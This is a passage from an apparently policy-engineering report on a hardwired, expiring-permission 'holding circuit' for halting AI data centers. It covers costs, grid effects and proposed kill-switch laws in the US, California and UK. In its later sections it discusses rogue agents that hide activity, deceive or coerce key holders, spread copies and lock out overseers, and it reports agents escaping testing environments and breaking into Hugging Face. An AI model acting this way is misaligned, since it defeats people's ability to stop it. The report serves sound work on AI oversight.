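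Demand also has to return gradually. NERC advises grid operators to include reconnection rates in their agreements with large loads. Shalin Savalia, who works on data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that load returning without a managed ramp can place unexpected demand on power plants still recovering from the loss of that load. Resetting breakers by hand restores power slowly, but demand rises more steeply when idle processors all resume training together, so software should start them in groups.

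### Wear, testing and staff

Switching computers off and on can break some of them. Parts expand and contract as their temperature changes, and a weak power supply may run for months but fail to restart. Training already puts the processors through frequent temperature swings, since a run with 20-second steps has more than 4,000 steps a day. A full shutdown cools the hardware further, so an owner can't assume it has the same effect as those swings.

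At an assumed $30,000 per processor, a halt that destroyed 40 of the 100,000 processors, or one in 2,500, would cost as much in hardware as in idle time. The owner could measure the actual loss rate during the first full test by counting the processors that fail to restart, though the rate might change as they age.

Full tests could cost less if the owner combined them with tests the grid company wants anyway. NERC recommends running new computing sites at both full load and no load, where possible, with their computers installed. Opening the holding circuit at the end of the full-load test would check the breakers and create the no-load condition. Later tests could coincide with planned maintenance.

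The design would also need about five employees to staff one desk around the clock, because a week has 168 hours and people take leave. They would watch the loops, handle missed renewals and call in teams to reset breakers. Routine tests of single loops and breakers would take perhaps 500 hours of technicians' time a year but wouldn't interrupt training.

### What less backup would save

An owner who accepts that the processors will sometimes stop may also decide to buy less backup power for them, as Microsoft did at Fairwater Atlanta. But a holding circuit works with or without generators, so the saving shouldn't count as a benefit of the circuit, although it could help pay for it.

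The saving depends on construction costs, which vary between sites. If a building without its computers costs $12 million per megawatt, and generators, UPSs and batteries for the processors account for an eighth of this, leaving them out of a 100-megawatt site would save $150 million, or $10 million a year over 15 years. Removing the UPS would also avoid its energy losses, which Mughees and colleagues put at 2–4%. At 3%, this would save about 26,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth $1.3 million.

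Under the new ride-through rules, a site would need some energy storage even if it had no generators, because the dips in 2024 lasted up to 66 milliseconds and ordinary server power supplies can carry their load for only about 20. Supplying 100 megawatts for half a second takes only 14 kilowatt-hours, but the equipment has to deliver the site's full power. If it cost $200,000 per megawatt, it would reduce the annual saving by $1.3 million, to about $10 million.

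The owner has to weigh that against the cost of blackouts. A blackout that stopped the processors for an hour and destroyed 17 minutes of work would cost about $256,000. There would have to be about 39 such blackouts a year for full backup to pay for itself. Leaving out full backup therefore looks sound for a training site with a good grid connection, even if the construction estimate is several times too high. A site that serves customers would also have to count their losses, and a site with no grid connection has more need of generators.

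Savalia cautions that meeting ride-through rules has its own costs, including fault recorders, new firmware and further tests. He expects some existing sites to lack the necessary equipment and some design changes to take years.

### A bill for a 100-megawatt training site

The costs below are for the example facility, which has full backup and 100,000 processors. Each processor draws one kilowatt, including its share of the servers and network. Newer processors draw more power, so the same building would hold fewer, but each processor-hour would be worth more. At $2 per processor-hour, the facility's computing is worth about $1.75 billion a year.

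No such facility exists, so nobody has measured the costs of this design, though engineers have measured how often training runs fail and how the grid responds when load disappears. The cost estimate is based on one full test a year and the false halt rates calculated earlier. Those rates are one halt every 2.8 years from missed renewals, with four of five keys needed, and one every 113 years from faults in the loops.

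| Item | Working | Cost per year | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, releases, relays and meters | $3 million over 10 years | $0.30 million | Assumed price |
| One full test | 6 hours at $200,000 | $1.20 million | Assumed duration and price |
| Missed renewals | 0.36 halts at $1.2 million | $0.43 million | Assumed 1% chance that a key holder misses a day |
| Faults in the loops | 0.009 halts at $1.26 million | $0.01 million | Assumed fault rates |
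| Damaged processors | 1.37 halts, 10 processors each, at $30,000 | $0.41 million | Assumed damage rate and price |
| Staff and routine tests | 5 people at $200,000, plus 500 hours at $100 | $1.05 million | Assumed pay |
| **Total** | | **$3.40 million** | |

The total is about 0.2% of the value of the facility's computing. If each halt lasted 24 hours instead of six, the total would rise to $8.3 million, or about 0.5%. With four reset teams, it would fall to about $2.4 million, provided the extra technicians already worked on site.

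Missed renewals cost about 40 times as much as faults in the loops. An owner who wanted fewer false halts should start with reminders and deputies for the key holders, since more wiring would barely change the total cost.

This estimate leaves out real halts, because nobody knows how often they would happen. They could last much longer than six hours, since before anyone restarted the AI system, investigators would want to know what it had done. Each day would cost $4.8 million in idle processors, so a two-week investigation would cost about $67 million, nearly 20 times the annual cost of the design.

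## Who could order a halt, and which AI incidents it would stop

The owner of an AI facility can stop it at any time, but officials would find it difficult to stop it against the owner's wishes. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what would happen if US officials tried to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could do so lawfully and quickly.

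### Six steps for stopping an AI system

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in order of escalation. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
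| 2. Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data center operators | Many companies have to act, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
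| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The white paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. Over several weeks, the AI agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments from them. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

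Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a case of moderate danger. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened. Their finding is therefore about what officials may lawfully do, and a frightened enough government might still cut the power and defend the decision in court afterward.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity law was not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved refuse to disconnect a facility, the realistic option is a court order, which takes time.

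A court order has the same weakness as an energize-to-trip circuit, which needs power to trigger a shutdown. Someone has to notice the problem, persuade a judge and get the order carried out, and the facility keeps running if any of these steps fails. If the facility instead needs a permission that expires, the people who renew it can let it lapse when they have doubts, and any legal dispute can take place while the processors are off.

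The holding circuit belongs on the fourth step of the ladder. It would work well if the operator were unreachable, because the permission would expire, or if the building network were compromised, because the loops aren't connected to it. It would be less effective against an unwilling operator, whose technicians could bypass the loops. It would not help if the AI system had deceived the key holders into thinking all was well, because they would renew the permission on time. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

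### Why a grid disconnection need not stop the computers

Texas already has a law for disconnecting large data centers from the grid. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. For those that connect after 2025, utilities must have equipment to cut their supply when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders controlled outages during a power shortage. In an emergency, large customers with backup generators can also be told to use them or reduce their demand.

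The law is meant to prevent a grid collapse, and a data center can serve that purpose by moving its whole load to diesel generators while its computers keep running. The law also applies only when electricity is short, so it gives ERCOT no grounds to disconnect a site because of an AI system's behavior.

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. If a utility opened its breaker to halt a site with days of generator fuel, the site could keep running until the fuel ran out.

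If a government cut grid power to a site like Fairwater Atlanta, where Microsoft left out backup power for the GPUs, the processors would probably stop almost at once. A site with no grid connection would be unaffected. A government's ability to stop an AI system through the grid therefore depends largely on how much backup power the owner bought.

A legislature could remove this uncertainty by requiring a contact that opens the holding loops when utility power fails. Opening the utility breaker would then stop the processors even if the generators were running. But every ordinary blackout would stop them too, which is a serious drawback when officials might never use their authority to order a halt.

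### What the proposals ask of the building

Three recent proposals would let a government order a shutdown directly. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for a similar power at state level. In the UK, Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) proposed "last-resort powers" over data centers.

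| Proposal | What it asks of the building | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Nothing specific | Introduced in the House on July 23, not law |
| California recommendations | Nothing among the announced recommendations | Not yet a bill |
| UK amendment NC12 | Shutdown equipment, secure communication channels and regular exercises | Opposed by the government and unlikely to become law |

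#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut down their systems. DW explains that a company would do this by disabling or throttling technical processes, not with a physical switch.

The Secretary could issue an order after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds need not cause any damage, such as when a system interferes with a lawful shutdown or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its telemetry (records of what it did). The government would check compliance through audits, data or site visits.

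A holding circuit would suit these duties well because it leaves storage powered.

The bill has two gaps that matter for a building-level halt. First, it covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It doesn't mention training, and a new company training its first large model wouldn't meet the revenue threshold, although the Secretary could change the definitions by rule. Second, the list of covered incidents excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". According to the Governor of California, models have escaped testing environments in dozens of recent incidents, and lawyers could dispute whether such an escape is still part of the test.

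The bill was introduced in July, according to U.S. Congress records, and has not become law. It would set a maximum fine of $20 million a day for violating its emergency-order provisions. At the prices assumed earlier, a service running at five sites earns $48 million a day, so a company could lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. The fine alone might not be enough to make it obey, but the Attorney General could also take it to court, and open defiance would alarm its customers.

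#### California

The California recommendations came from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The recommendations would have companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state could use this power when companies refuse to contain a system, and that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut those systems down.

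A demonstration is much better evidence that a shutdown works than a written plan, as owners of untested emergency power-off buttons have found. But a company could demonstrate that its software stops a model without ever cutting power at a breaker, and that test would not show what happens if the software has been compromised.

Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

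#### The UK amendment

Sobel's amendment would impose the most demanding requirements on the data center itself. Regulations under it would require operators to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, maintain secure channels to the government and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. The amendment doesn't specify the equipment, so the regulations could require a hardwired circuit or allow a command sent over a network.

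The equipment rules would cover sites used for training, but the power to order a halt would apply only in an emergency involving an AI system available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. That power might not cover a dangerous model still in training.

The amendment had backers from several parties, but the House of Commons had not considered it by June 3. In September the government opposed a proposal by MPs and members of the House of Lords for a last-resort shutdown power, though this did not formally end the proposal. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The main reason, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking access in the UK wouldn't stop people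 from developing or misusing the models elsewhere.

This is a good argument against relying on a national switch to control AI in general, but a weaker one against being able to turn off a UK data center, because a harmful system running there would lose those processors whatever happened abroad. The government's position makes more sense if it expects the danger to come from foreign data centers, as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo does. He told the BBC that an emergency switch would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the US.

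The government has since chosen to seek more information about AI systems instead. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on October 19 the government tabled its own amendment on AI-enabled cyber incidents, to understand how they happen and prevent more. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause that would let officials inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

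Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The criticism fits the US bill but is less fair to Sobel's amendment, which falls outside the white paper's US scope.

### Where cutting power fits

Cutting power to a building is one of many possible kill switches. Feldgoise and colleagues sort them by level, from the infrastructure an AI system needs (chips and buildings) to the software and communications it acts through. Each level has narrow and broad options, such as blocking one network address or cutting the connections between many. Halting a whole facility is a broad option at the infrastructure level.

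The appropriate response depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the person's account or IP address, and shutting down a whole data center would be disproportionate. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, officials may need several broad measures at once, which takes more coordination.

Before ordering any of these measures, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked. A holding circuit makes the last two much easier to establish, because the panel has a known location and known key holders, and the meters show whether each row has lost power. Officials would still have to work out which building to halt.

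Reaching the right people can also take a long time. ControlAI, which campaigns for shutdown powers, warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who noticed a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to get it shut down. It also says governments have no infrastructure for responding to an AI emergency.

Companies are trying to speed up their own response. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI overhauled its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully autonomous. Such a system could respond long before an official knew about the problem, and it could open the holding loops if lower-level software failed. It would also cause false halts. One false halt a month at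 the example training site, at $1.2 million each, would cost over four times as much as everything else in the design.

### Which incidents a halt would stop

Halting a facility stops whatever is running on its processors. It doesn't undo what an AI system has already done, and it doesn't affect copies of the system running elsewhere.

| Incident | Effect of halting one facility |
|---|---|
| A training run in that building shows dangerous behavior | The run stops, and its checkpoints stay on disk |
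| A training run is spread over several buildings | The run may continue in the others |
| An agent attacks an outside platform while its model runs in the building | The agent stops, but any programs it left on other computers may not |
| The extortion agent in the Brown example has no other copies | The agent stops, but its victims still have to secure their systems |
| A harmful model serves customers from five sites | The other four continue |
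| Copies are running abroad or at unknown sites | Only the copies in the building stop |
| Anyone can download the model's weights | Almost none |

A facility halt would work best during training, because a large run needs a huge number of processors in a few places and its owner knows where they are. Colgan and colleagues note that serving a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. A facility halt therefore becomes less useful once a model leaves the site where the company trained it. The US bill focuses on this later stage, when companies are already selling access.

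Timing matters as much as location. A halt contains an AI system only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}} < t_{\text{spread}}$$

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, agree to stop the system and cut the power, and *t*<sub>spread</sub> is the time before the system is running somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves, and caution that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. Against those, they think pulling the plug is unlikely to work.

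The holding circuit is most valuable where monitoring is already good. Suppose an agent operates for three weeks before anyone notices, a court takes five days to issue an order and the operator needs an hour to carry it out. The total is about 26 days. Withdrawing permission at once would remove the five days in court, but the three weeks would remain. If monitors instead spotted the problem in 10 minutes, the court would account for nearly all of the delay, and withdrawing permission at once would cut the total from five days to minutes.

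*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says faster data center shutdown may be "a minor palliative", partly because people may not notice how powerful a system has become until it is too late. That seems right for a system that escaped weeks ago, but too pessimistic for a closely observed training run, where staff might see a warning sign while every copy is still in buildings they control.

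Once copies of a rogue AI have spread around the world, the remaining options are much worse. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue system. The first two would do enormous harm to people who depend on electronics or the internet. That harm is a good reason to want a reliable way to stop a system early, even if it works only in known buildings.

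ControlAI also suggests infrastructure for an international kill switch, which could in principle reach sites abroad. But governments would have to trust one another with the power to stop their most valuable computers, and a country that declined to join could keep its own running.

### Objections and replies

#### Officials could abuse the power

A US agency has already caused something close to a shutdown without a kill switch law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality at that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it.

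Supporters of a shutdown law can reply that rules would be an improvement. Under the US bill, the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Sobel's amendment would require a report to Parliament within seven days and let the High Court cancel certain enforcement measures or award compensation.

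These safeguards would work slowly. A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend a US order, and the Secretary has five days to answer it, so a mistaken order could last a week before the first decision. For the example training site, a week of idle processors would cost about $34 million, and the bill provides no compensation.

A holding signal controlled by an outside body adds a danger that neither proposal addresses. The facility stops whenever the signal lapses, which makes it safe against faults but also makes the system easier to abuse. An official who wants to punish a company could fail to renew its permission and blame a delay, whereas a court can review an order to shut down. A law could reduce this risk by requiring written reasons for every refusal and a quick hearing afterward, or by dividing the keys among several independent bodies so that one hostile official could not stop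 the facility alone.

Better wiring can't settle who would use these powers, what they would shut off or when their use would be justified. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that all three remain unclear.

#### Attackers could use the switch

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the US bill on security grounds. Researchers who proposed remote licensing for AI chips also warned that a badly implemented switch could become a target for criminals, Slashdot reported in 2024.

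This concern, like NVIDIA's objection to kill switches in chips, applies much more to switches that work over a network than to a local circuit, so Sobel's secure channels would need particular care.

The Examiner article describes a hypothetical AI system that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown command in the same software might well fail, but changing passwords wouldn't disable a relay, which doesn't use one. The example therefore supports a physical halt better than it supports having no switch.

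#### A halt could harm people who depend on the service

A shared data center may hold hospital records and payment systems as well as the AI system that officials want to stop. If the agent in the Brown example occupied one of 74 rows, halting the whole building would also stop the other 73, which were not involved in the incident.

The operator could instead open the two breakers that feed the agent's row and disconnect any rack batteries there. This would be far less disruptive, but it works only if someone knows which row to stop and the agent isn't using others. The US bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and lists moving users to a backup system or an earlier model among the measures to consider.

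#### People might not use it

The staff at Daejeon held back from cutting the power even with a fire in front of them. The evidence of an AI emergency might be much weaker, perhaps a few strange log entries, and the person who stopped the system might have to defend the decision for years. According to Colgan and colleagues, one way the earlier steps could fail is that people don't agree quickly enough that control has been lost.

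An expiring permission helps because the facility stops even if people can't agree to stop it, but only if renewal hasn't become a habit. Regular exercises, as in Sobel's amendment, would at least make stopping familiar. An owner could go further by letting the permission lapse on purpose once a year and using the halt as the annual full test.
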